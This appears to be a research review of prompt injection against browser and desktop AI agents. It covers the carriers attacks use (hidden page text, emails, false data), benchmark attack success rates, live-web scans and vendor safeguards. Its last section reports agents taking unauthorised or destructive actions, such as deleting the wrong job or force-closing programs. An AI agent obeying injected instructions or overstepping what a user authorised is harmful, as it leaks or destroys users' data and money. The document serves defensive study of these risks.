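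The harness then has to pass the text to the model. A comment in a page's code reaches an agent that receives the code, but not one that receives only screenshots. A filter can also remove the text before it reaches the model.

Next, the text has to change what the agent decides to do. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), which tests web agents, describes the text as competing with the user's request for control of the agent's next action.

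An agent is more likely to follow an injected instruction that resembles the user's task. In one experiment for *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) put malicious emails in the inbox of an agent running Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent attempted the attacker's task in 97% of cases when the user had asked it to reply to the harmless emails, and in 17% when the user had asked only for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so an instruction to send something looks less out of place.

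A model can point out a malicious instruction and still obey it. This happened in six of the 5,200 trials in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), which used injections from real web pages.

Finally, the agent has to carry out the action with the access it has. It may fail because it lacks the necessary permission, the user refuses a request for confirmation, or it isn't capable enough to finish. An unfinished attack can still do damage. If the attacker wanted a file uploaded and then deleted, an agent that manages only the upload has already leaked the file.

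### What can carry an instruction

The choice of carrier affects who can attack, whether the user might notice and which agents receive the text.

| Carrier | Who can place it | What a person would see | Which agents receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible text | The site's owner or anyone allowed to post there | The text itself | Almost all |
| Hidden text and page code | Mostly the site's owner | Usually nothing | Those that read the page's text or code |
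| Image | Anyone who can upload a picture or buy an advertisement | The words, if they are large enough | Those that receive images or screenshots |
| Document | Anyone who can share a file with the user | Whatever the document displays | Those that open the file |
| Email or chat message | Anyone who can contact the user | The message, apart from any hidden text | Those with access to the inbox |
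| False data | Anyone who can write text the agent will retrieve | Text that may look odd but gives no order | Those that retrieve it |

These carriers overlap, since an email can contain an image or a document. Jones and colleagues list another carrier, the output of the agent's other tools, such as error messages and file lists. Email is particularly convenient for attackers because they don't have to guess which websites the agent will visit.

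### What screenshots change

Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on real websites would not appear in a screenshot. About 70% were in places that browsers don't display, such as HTTP headers (technical information a server sends with a page) or comments in the page's code. Much of the rest was in faint colours, behind other elements or outside the visible part of the page.

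The researchers define hidden text broadly, including any text with a contrast ratio below 4.5 to 1. Many people can read grey text below that ratio, and an agent using screenshots might too.

Attackers can still use visible text, such as a banner, to manipulate an agent that sees only the screen. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a person would usually spot the attacks they tested, but they assume the user has delegated the task and isn't watching. An agent that uses both screenshots and page text, as Claude in Chrome does, can receive both visible and hidden instructions.

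Giving a model the page's code is not necessarily more dangerous than giving it plain text. Khodayari and colleagues asked 13 models to summarise pages containing injections, and presented each page in four ways:

- With plain text, the model followed the injection in 3.9% of trials.
- With the page's code, the rate was 1.1%.
- With a structured snapshot of the displayed page, it was also 1.1%.
- With the server's raw response, it was 0.2%.

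The page's code may help because it shows that a passage was hidden, whereas in plain text the passage looks like any other. But the raw response was often too long for the model, and 25.8% of the trials that used it ended in an error, so some of the apparent safety came from the model failing to read the page at all.

Liao and colleagues found that using accessibility trees instead of screenshots could also reduce the number of successful attacks, but agents using the trees sometimes completed fewer of the user's own tasks.

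### VPI-Bench

Cao and colleagues built imitations of Amazon, Booking.com, BBC News, Messenger and an email service, and created 306 test cases, each with a harmless user request and a visible attack. The attack appeared in a pop-up on the shopping, travel and news sites, and as a message on the other two. About 72% of the cases involved access to the computer itself, such as its files, while the rest stayed in the browser.

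The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 3.7 with Anthropic's computer-use tools. They also tested GPT-5, GPT-4o, Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3 with Browser Use, an open-source framework for browser agents. They gave the record of each run to three language models and used the models' votes to determine whether the agent had attempted or completed the attacker's task. On a sample that people had also labelled, the votes matched those labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completed attacks.

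The attack success rate, shown as "completed" in the table, is the share of attacked scenarios in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

| Platform | Sonnet 3.5 attempted | Sonnet 3.5 completed | Sonnet 3.7 attempted | Sonnet 3.7 completed | Completed in Browser Use, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 5.6% | 4.4% | 47.8% | 31.7% | 73.7–100% |
| Booking.com | 17.8% | 12.2% | 59.4% | 36.7% | 75.4–98.3% |
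| BBC News | 1.1% | 0% | 19.4% | 16.7% | 49.1–96.5% |
| Messenger | 53.9% | 51.3% | 59.0% | 46.2% | 16.7–76.7% |
| Email | 46.2% | 44.9% | 38.5% | 37.2% | 30.0–50.0% |

These models are now old, so the figures are mainly useful for comparing types of attack. Sonnet 3.5 resisted most of the pop-ups but completed about half of the attacks that arrived as messages. It explicitly recognised 64% of the attacks on Booking.com, while neither Claude model recognised more than 16% of those in email. Ordinary emails often contain requests, so malicious requests are harder to spot there.

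The newer Sonnet 3.7 did much worse than Sonnet 3.5 against pop-ups. Cao and colleagues suggest that Claude was most cautious on the BBC site because summarising the news doesn't require access to the user's information and because pop-ups are unusual there. But five of the six models in Browser Use completed more than 80% of the attacks on the same site, so these reasons can't be the whole explanation.

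Sonnet 3.7 completed every Amazon attack in Browser Use but only 31.7% with Anthropic's own tools. The researchers attribute the gap to Anthropic's safeguards, which probably helped. But the two setups faced different test cases and gave the model different tools, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap the safeguards explain.

The pop-up results also assume that an attacker could control part of a trusted site, such as a seller's page on Amazon. Cao and colleagues argue that this is possible, but Liao and colleagues consider pop-ups unrealistic in this setting because large platforms restrict what outsiders can add to a page. The Messenger and email results are more convincing because an attacker can send someone a message without controlling any part of the site.

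Two other experiments were less conclusive. Placing the attack later in the task made Sonnet 3.5 more vulnerable and Sonnet 3.7 less so. Adding a warning about attacks to the agent's standing instructions helped some combinations of model and platform and made others worse.

### From a web page to the user's files

A web page normally can't delete the user's documents, because the browser isolates the page's code from the rest of the computer. But a desktop agent can read the page and then open a terminal or file manager, so instructions in the page's text could lead it to delete those documents. Like the agent that copied a bank balance into a recipe site, it carries text past the browser's protections without breaking them.

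Each step of an attack may look harmless. Jones and colleagues describe how an agent could download, save and then run a file, with each action making sense in context. In one of their case studies, such a chain gave the attacker full control of the agent's container without triggering low-level alerts.

Liao and colleagues designed RedTeamCUA to test this path from the web to the desktop. They connected a virtual computer running Ubuntu to copies of three kinds of website: a file-sharing service, a forum and a workplace chat service. They combined nine ordinary tasks, such as installing software or setting up a project, with 24 attacks. Some attacks deleted files or disrupted the computer, while others sent private files out through one of the websites. They also varied the wording of the user's request and the injection, for a total of 864 tests.

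In the main experiment, each agent started on the page containing the injection, so that it would not look safe just because it failed to reach that page. The researchers ran each test three times and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once, which gives a higher success rate than a single try would. Programs checked whether the attack had succeeded, and GPT-4o judged whether the agent had attempted it.

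GPT-4o was the most vulnerable model, attempting 92.5% of the attacks and completing 66.2%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with computer-use tools attempted 64.4% and completed 42.9%. OpenAI's Operator completed only 7.6%, largely because it paused to ask for confirmation or when it detected an injection, and these pauses were counted as blocked attacks. When a simulated user approved everything, Operator's completion rate rose to 30.9%.

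The gap between attempts and successes was widest for data theft, which takes more steps than deleting a file. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model with computer-use tools, attempted 97% of the data thefts in the chat service but completed only 12%. None of the agents completed a theft through the forum or the file-sharing service. Chat was the most dangerous of the three sites overall in these tests, possibly because agents trust direct messages more than public comments, though sending data is also easier and more natural in a chat service. When the goal was to damage data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 60% of attacks in both chat messages and shared files, compared with 52% in forum comments.

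Liao and colleagues then selected 50 of the most successful attacks and made the agents find the injected page themselves. They inspected each run to see what had stopped the attack.

| Agent | Never reached the page | Ignored the injection | Detected it or paused for approval | Tried and failed | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | 4 | 6 | 33 | 2 | 5 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 15 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 25 of 50 |
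| Claude Opus 4 | 11 | 9 | 0 | 6 | 24 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 38 of 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 of 50 |

With Sonnet 3.7, nearly half of the attacks failed because the agent couldn't find the page or finish the job. Opus 4.5 was much more capable but rarely recognised an attack, so 83% of attacks against it succeeded. Opus 4.6 detected half of the attacks and completed all the others. Better navigation had removed the accidental protection of the earlier models, so only detection still stopped attacks.

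These rates are much higher than an ordinary user would face, because the researchers chose tasks that several agents had already failed. Opus 4.6 is also no longer current. Across the wider set of tests, attacks succeeded less often when the user gave specific instructions, which left fewer decisions to the agent.

### False data that gives no order

An attacker can also mislead an agent without telling it to do anything. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies text that an agent mistakes for trusted information, such as the name of an email's sender. Suppose a user asks an agent to apply the fix that a software project's maintainer recommended. If the agent believes that a stranger's comment came from the maintainer, it will apply the stranger's fix instead.

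The researchers compared the two kinds of attack in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving services such as email and banking. An agent running GPT-5.2 fell for 0.2% of 935 attacks that gave it instructions, but for 49.1% of 108 attacks that used false data.

Training a model to ignore instructions in web pages doesn't help much when an attack uses false data instead of instructions. Comparing the agent's actions with the user's request doesn't help much either, because the actions may match the request. Choi and colleagues tested a defence that makes this comparison, much as an action classifier does, and it allowed 94 of the 108 false-data attacks. Only one of the defences they tested stopped every attack, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 86.5% to 36.5%.

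Attacks using false data also worked against real products. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source extension Nanobrowser clicked page elements the attacker had chosen. The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI accepted malicious code as though they had reviewed it. They asked the user for approval first, but their explanations relied on the same false data and made the change look safe. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the reports, but Nanobrowser's developers had not replied by publication.

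### Injections on the live web

Researchers staged all of the attacks described so far to study them. According to Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*, LayerX reported in June 2026 that all six browser agents it tried in another staged test had handed over login details. Mascellino writes that OpenAI then fixed Atlas, Anthropic's patch for Claude failed, Perplexity closed the report without acting, and three smaller vendors did not respond.

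Khodayari and colleagues searched for injections in about half of an October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Among 1.2 billion addresses, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. Those pages belonged to only 285 hosts. The true number of injections is probably higher, because they searched for known phrases and could have missed unusual wording or other languages.

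Site operators had placed 81% of these injections themselves. About 18% were in material that other people supplied for publication, such as job advertisements. Only 2% were in comments and similar posts, although many laboratory tests use hostile forum replies.

Most of the injections also had little to do with taking over a user's accounts. The researchers added results from two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387, and sorted them by purpose. More than half were meant to make an AI system produce useless output. Thousands of others were meant to protect a site's content or identify bots, and some promoted a product or website. Only 13 were meant to obtain secret information, and 157 contained destructive commands.

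In the summarising test, models followed the injected instructions in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. The highest rate was 8%, for small models reading plain text. Summarising gives an agent few opportunities to cause harm, so the result is weak evidence about agents that can send email or change files.

Later scans also found few serious attacks. The security company Signals Corps searched 217 million web responses and found 7,959 sites that addressed AI agents in their headers, but only 30 injection attempts (Andrews, 2026, *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*). Khodayari and colleagues counted thousands of injections in headers, partly because they counted each affected page separately, and one site can send the same header with every page.

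In April 2026, Google reported that it had searched Common Crawl and found pranks, attempts to influence AI summaries and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. The malicious ones were mostly crude. They increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the totals, so the rise could represent very few pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that the security company Forcepoint also found no sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, but did find the same templates on several domains, which it took as a sign of organised tools.

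None of these scans covers private email, workplace chat or shared documents, and Common Crawl also omits most social media. Messages were among the most effective ways to deliver attacks in laboratory tests, so finding few attacks on public pages doesn't show that they are rare in inboxes.

Some live attacks try to take money. Mascellino's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. One used fake software documentation to persuade coding agents to pay $3 in cryptocurrency for a bogus licence key. The other impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. The attackers had pushed both sites up the search results, so an agent could find them without anyone sending it a link.

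Zscaler tested the sites on its own agent with 26 models. Four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the payment. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the fake DeBank site legitimate, but neither did so when Zscaler supplied the real site for comparison. Zscaler did not establish whether either campaign had taken money from real users.

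## How often prompt injection succeeds against current models

When Anthropic moved Claude in Chrome out of beta, it reported that no attack in its browser test had succeeded against Opus 5 with all the safeguards on. The security company PromptArmor tested agents doing office work in *FrontierBreach*, and attacks on the same model succeeded 10% of the time. Both results can be correct because the companies used different attacks and tasks, and such percentages mean little unless the reader knows what each company counted.

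### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate can be the share of attempts that succeed or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts in each of ten scenarios, and 50 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. The rate per attempt is 5%. The rate per scenario is 10% if all 50 successes came from one scenario, and 100% if every scenario had five.

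Some testers also leave out attacks that the agent never saw. Anthropic does this in its browser tests, where the agent sometimes takes a route that avoids the hostile page. In the latest tests, Opus 4.5 encountered fewer of the attacks than newer models did, but those it encountered succeeded at the highest rate of any model tested. Leaving out unseen attacks gives a better measure of how well a model resists, but it overstates how often an attack planted on a page would work.

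Testers define success differently too. One public competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply to the user gave no clue that it had. The organisers added the second condition because most users read only that reply. The full record of an agent's actions and the model's written reasoning are usually too long to check. A test without this condition would produce a higher success rate for the same attacks. Only eight of the competition's 41 scenarios involved computer use, so its overall results mostly describe agents that write code or call tools directly.

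Success rates also depend on the attacker. A fixed attacker works through a list prepared in advance, as in VPI-Bench, while an adaptive attacker changes the attack after seeing it fail. In November 2025, Anthropic used an adaptive program that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. The company says human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding new kinds of attack, so even tests with an adaptive program probably understate how often a determined person would succeed.

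Testers can attack the model alone or the whole product, including any filters and approval steps. Testing the whole product gives a result closer to what a user faces, while testing the model alone shows what happens when the other layers fail to stop an attack.

These rates all assume that somebody is attacking, so they are not the chance that an ordinary task goes wrong. Injections seem to be rare on public web pages. But even a low success rate can be worthwhile for an attacker who targets many agents. If 100,000 agents read the same malicious email and 0.3% of them obeyed it, the attacker would have 300 victims.

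### What happens when the attacker keeps trying

An attacker who can email someone once can usually do it again. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, then the chance that all k tries fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

On a general prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, the reported success rate of a single attack try against Opus 5 was 0.2%. If tries were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 would be 1 − 0.998^15, or about 3%. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports 2.0% after 15 tries. Rounding could account for most of the difference, because a true single-try rate of 0.15% would predict 2.2%.

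Rounding can't explain the gaps in some other tests. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, an online summary of figures Anthropic published in April 2026, includes results for Mythos Preview on the ART benchmark. VentureBeat reported results for Opus 4.6 against up to 200 tries, and the single-try rate matches the one Anthropic gives for computer use.

| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Predicted if tries were independent | Reported |
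|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan's benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Mythos Preview, ART | 0.6% | 100 | 45% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use without safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

If the tries against Opus 4.6 had been independent, the attacker would have passed 78.6% after eight of them.

Tries aren't independent, mainly because attacks succeed more easily in some scenarios than in others. If a model always follows injected instructions to forward a calendar invitation but never follows any others, and calendar invitations make up 5% of the scenarios, an attacker will succeed in 5% of scenarios with either one try or 100 tries at each, because every try fails in the other 95%. Real models are less extreme, but any such variation between scenarios makes the formula's prediction too high. Later tries may also resemble earlier ones that failed.

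But an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure, has a better chance on the tenth try than on the first, and could in principle succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the three tests above, this effect was too weak to offset the differences between scenarios.

Safeguards lowered the attack success rate against Opus 4.6 after 200 tries from 78.6% to 57.1%. These percentages match 11 and 8 successes out of 14, so the test may have had as few as 14 scenarios. In that case, a single success more or less would have changed the rate by about seven points.

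The relevant success rate depends on how many tries an attacker gets. Someone who posts a single comment on a forum gets one try at each agent that reads it, so the single-try rate applies. The rate after many tries is more relevant to an executive whose agent answers email from strangers, because an attacker can keep sending messages.

### The Gray Swan benchmark

Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents that come with its models, include results on an outside prompt injection benchmark from Gray Swan. After 15 tries, the attack success rate was 5.5% for Opus 4.8, 2.8% for Fable 5, 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5, The Decoder reported. Mythos 5 had Anthropic's best result at its release, but Opus 5 has since beaten it.

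Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards for subjects such as biology, so the difference between 2.8% and 2.6% probably means nothing. The fall from 5.5% to 2.0% is more likely to reflect a real change. But the benchmark covers prompt injection in general, and a model that does well on it could still do worse when it has to read a screen.

ART showed much wider differences between companies in April. After 100 tries, the attack success rate was 4.8% for Mythos Preview and as high as 75.6% for Google's Gemini models, the most vulnerable of the 14 models tested. Google has since released the Gemini 4 models, which did much better in PromptArmor's test.

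### Training and content probes

Training is one of Anthropic's two main ways of stopping Claude from obeying an injection. Anthropic puts injections into simulated web pages and rewards the model for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions sound urgent or official. The injections come from a library of attacks found by Anthropic's automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. When a new attack works on a current model, the company adds it to the library and uses it to train later models and safeguards.

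The second is a set of probes, detectors trained to scan a tool's output before Claude acts on it. If Claude opens an email, for example, a probe checks its contents. When the probe finds a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, ask the user before continuing. Anthropic's detectors also look for manipulated images and deceptive buttons.

Claude still reads the email and decides what to do, because a probe of this kind doesn't delete the email or block the next action. If the probe misses the attack, Claude has only its training to rely on when it decides. The action classifier runs later and can block the action. The Decoder describes screening and blocking as two barriers that an attacker has to beat independently, but they are only that strong if they miss different attacks. An injection that looks like part of the user's task might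 get past both.

Both methods depend on known attacks, and Anthropic's figures suggest that they work much less well against new ones. In a test from November 2025, the new safeguards cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. In a later test with stronger attacks, the best of those November safeguards cut the rate only from 17.6% to 16.7%. The conditions weren't identical, since Opus 4.5 used extended thinking only in the later test. Anthropic had also switched to a grading method with fewer false positives, but that would have lowered the later figures. The most likely explanation is that the probes had learned to recognise the older attacks and missed most of the new ones.

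### Anthropic's browser tests since 2025

Anthropic has now published results from several browser tests, which differ in their attacks and in the models they cover.

| Test | Attacks | Model | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, August 2025 | 123 test cases | Claude in the pilot extension | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| Beta, November 2025 | Adaptive program, 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
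| General release, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the safeguards of November 2025 |
| General release, 2026 | Stronger attacks from professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0%, with current probes and action classifier |

Only comparisons within the same test are reliable. The biggest change between the second and third rows was the test, so the last column doesn't show that Claude became much safer, then far more dangerous, then perfectly safe.

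The pilot figures are for "autonomous mode", in which the extension acted without asking the user. Anthropic didn't recommend this mode, and by default the user had to approve sites and confirm risky actions. Willison (2025), in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, praised the company's openness about the risks but called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate". He also doubted that ordinary users could make good decisions about those risks, which the default settings required them to do.

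In November, Anthropic tested four models with the pilot's safeguards and with improved ones. The pilot's safeguards did little, cutting the attack success rate from 13.8% to 10.7% for Sonnet 4 and from 8.0% to 7.6% for Opus 4.5. With the improved safeguards, the rates for all four models were between 1.4% and 2.4%. Each figure came from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts. Anthropic said a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk.

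By the time of the general release, no attack in Anthropic's original test succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, even without the probes and classifier, so the company retired the test. Results from its replacement show that the models themselves have improved, as the same attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With current safeguards, none succeeded against Sonnet 5, Opus 5 or Mythos 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic says that it checked each of these successes by hand and that all were in low-severity scenarios.

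The Opus 5 system card gives very similar figures. The Decoder reports an attack success rate of 0% across 129 browser scenarios in Auto Mode, which turns on both the screening and the blocking, and 3.7% without it. Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, had a rate of 0.93% without the extra protection.

The true success rate could be as high as about 2%, even though no attack succeeded in the 129 scenarios. If attacks worked in 2.3% of all scenarios like these, a random sample of 129 would contain no successes about one time in 20. This estimate covers only attacks similar to the ones Anthropic tried. The Decoder contrasts Anthropic's result with OpenAI's admission in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

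### Computer use outside the browser

Opus 4.6 was much more vulnerable to attacks on computer use than the model Anthropic tested two months later. These are the April 2026 figures for a single try, from *Prompt Injection Robustness*:

| Model | Without extended thinking | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 20.0% | 17.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14.4% | 12.0% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.39% | 0.43% |

Longer reasoning helped the two older models slightly and made no real difference to Mythos Preview. The about 40-fold gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview is far larger than any gain from longer reasoning. In the browser, an attack on Mythos Preview without safeguards succeeded in one case out of 148.

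Anthropic has since released Mythos 5, which it placed between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview on computer-use safety, so robustness has not improved with every release. It later reported that Opus 5 matched or beat Opus 4.8 across its tests of agent safety, with the largest gains in resisting injections in coding, computer use and browser use. Anthropic's summary does not give separate figures for these three areas. All these results predate Fable 5.2. That model's November 2026 system card has a section on prompt injection, which *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists among the topics it reviews.

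### What OpenAI's figures leave out

On 7 October 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol a robustness score of 99.99% against direct prompt injection and 97.13% against indirect injection (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). A direct injection arrives in the conversation itself, while an indirect one arrives in a web page, email or other outside content. The scores imply failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, so indirect attacks succeeded almost 300 times as often as direct ones.

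OpenAI's results for an earlier model had the same pattern. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported low failure rates for direct attacks and higher ones for attacks through tools and outside content. The higher rates are the important ones for an agent that reads strangers' web pages, and a headline figure of 99.99% is not relevant there.

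But even the indirect score doesn't show how safely a model operates a browser or a desktop. VentureBeat criticised OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 for not separating the results by surface, meaning the kind of work the agent was doing when it was attacked. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a single section on prompt injection, with no subsections for coding, browsing or computer use. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has one section. OpenAI published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November.

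Anthropic reports separate results for coding, computer use and browser use, along with results from a live bug bounty that rewards outsiders for attacks that work. It has no separate category for email, workplace chat or shared documents. Its browser scenarios may include some of these, but a single browser figure would not show any difference between them. This omission is significant because attacks in messages worked far better than attacks in pop-ups against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in VPI-Bench.

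Suppose a company wants an agent to process invoices that arrive by email and enter them in a desktop accounting program. It could use Anthropic's computer-use results to estimate the risk of prompt injection in the accounting program, but would have to guess the risk from handling the email. OpenAI's single score would leave it guessing the risk for both steps.

### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor tested 22 models from American and Chinese companies on the same attacks, which allows comparison between companies that report their own results differently. It started with GDPval, an existing set of professional tasks, and added attacks based on ones its researchers had seen in real incidents or products. In one task, the agent analyses a bond portfolio and recommends a trading strategy. The attackers' goals included stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission.

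| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

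The order at the top of the leaderboard is uncertain because the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2 overlap. Every rate on the leaderboard matches a whole number of successes out of 210, so these two models probably differ by five successful attacks (16 against 21). The gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference.

Differences further down the table are much clearer. Attacks succeeded in 34.9% of cases across the first 21 models PromptArmor tested, so the leading models' low rates are far from typical. Newer models aren't always safer. For example, attacks succeeded much more often against Kimi K3.1 Pro, by some measures the best model with downloadable weights, than against Kimi K3. Someone who picks a model for its ability or price could end up with an agent several times easier to hijack.

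PromptArmor labels its results "k=5". In these benchmarks, that usually means a case counts as a success if any of five tries works. If so, a 10% success rate is equivalent to about 2.1% for each independent try, which would put Fable 5.2 and Opus 5 much closer to Anthropic's own figures for models without extra safeguards. If PromptArmor instead averaged five runs, its results differ greatly from Anthropic's.

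### Why outside testers still succeed

The tasks are one source of disagreement. PromptArmor argues that existing benchmarks understate the danger because they use simplified, chatbot-like scenarios and old attacks that no longer work on the best models. Anthropic retired its first browser test, which supports the point about old attacks. A long office task also gives an attacker more places to hide an instruction, and more steps during which the agent might act on it. Anthropic's browser tests are still the better guide to Claude in Chrome, because they include its safeguards and the kinds of page it opens.

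The attacker's freedom probably matters more. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of Claude Code's Auto Mode. Anthropic commissioned the first from an outside company, and no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. The researcher Johann Rehberger then reported success in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of tries with an attack aimed at that product. Both results concern a coding agent, and Rehberger's small sample can't show how common such weaknesses are. But a criminal needs only one reliable attack, and 720 failed runs of other attacks don't rule one out. Heaton argues that buyers read such a score as a general promise of safety when the test supports only a narrow claim.

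The companies have opposing commercial interests. Anthropic and OpenAI want customers to trust their agents with email and company records, while PromptArmor sells security and advertises FrontierBreach as having the highest attack success rates on leading models from every provider. A test designed to break models will produce higher success rates than one designed to check a product before release. This doesn't make either set of figures false. Anthropic has published results that make its products look bad, including the 78.6% for Opus 4.6, and PromptArmor gave the best score to a Google model that it could easily have left out.

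Gray Swan falls somewhere between the two. It built its benchmark independently, but Anthropic published the results for Claude and decides what goes into its system cards. Evidence for a near-zero rate would be more persuasive if outsiders attacked the complete product, wrote new attacks for it and published every result. Anthropic's bug bounty meets some of these conditions, since the attackers are outsiders and can adapt their attacks.

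Testing only whether attackers can make an agent obey their instructions would not be enough. Tests by Choi and colleagues showed that a model can resist almost all such attacks and still be easy to mislead with false data. For example, it might send money to the wrong person because a stranger's message appeared to come from a colleague.

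## Actions the user never authorised, and the approvals meant to stop them

An agent can also send money to the wrong person when nobody is trying to mislead it. It might confuse two customers with similar names, or treat a payment as part of the job when the user never mentioned one. Training against prompt injection and scanning for hostile text don't prevent these errors, because there is no hostile text. The remaining defence is to check each action against what the user wanted, by asking the user or having another model decide.

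### What a request authorises

A request authorises the action the user asked for and the steps it reasonably implies, within any limits the user has stated. Anything else is unauthorised, even if it would be useful. For example, if a user asks an agent to book a flight to Madrid for under €300, the agent may search airline websites and enter the user's name. It may not add travel insurance, or buy a €340 ticket even if nothing cheaper is available.

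Permissions describe what the software lets an agent do, which may be more than the user authorised. An agent with approval to use an email app could delete the whole mailbox without exceeding its permissions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, participants described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the participants had asked.

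The implied steps cause most of the difficulty, since users rarely list what is off limits. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a casual request to clean up a folder of five files: two project files, two pieces of junk and an old backup of login credentials. The agent should delete only the junk. An agent that also deletes the backup is capable of doing the task correctly but has gone beyond what the user authorised.

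Researchers and companies define unauthorised actions differently. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) judges actions by whether a reasonable user who read all the changes would be surprised or annoyed, and takes account of permissive phrases such as "do whatever it takes". Claude Code's action classifier is stricter. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it treats whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "can we fix this?" as a question, not an instruction. This rule will sometimes block a step the user would have welcomed.

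### Wrong targets, extra steps and destructive shortcuts

Some unauthorised actions hit the wrong target. In an example Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user said "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have belonged to someone else.

An agent can also act on the right target but do more than the user asked. When someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, it tried to use a role with full administrative control, and the classifier caught the mismatch, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

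When an agent takes a destructive shortcut, something has usually blocked its task first. In one desktop test, an agent met an unexpected prompt in the office program LibreOffice, then repeatedly shut the program down and ignored its warnings about recovering documents.

These errors need different remedies. An agent that picks the wrong job has made a factual mistake, which showing the user the job's name and owner might be enough to prevent, but an agent that takes a shortcut may already have all the relevant facts. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic (2026) reported that the model still sometimes took "reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goal. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity, which indicated that the model was aware of crossing a line at the time. If that is right, telling the model more clearly what is forbidden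 may not be enough. Anthropic had documented similar overeager behaviour in its system card for Opus 4.6.

A user who is watching can also step in. OpenAI advises Codex users to stay present when a task involves account, security or payment settings, and lets them stop the agent or take over the computer at any time.

### Tests on real desktops

OS-Harm, which Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues published in 2025, tests agents that operate a graphical desktop. It covers deliberate misuse by the user, prompt injection and misbehaviour by the model. In the misbehaviour tasks, the only ones where the request is harmless and there is no attacker, the agents occasionally took unsafe actions.

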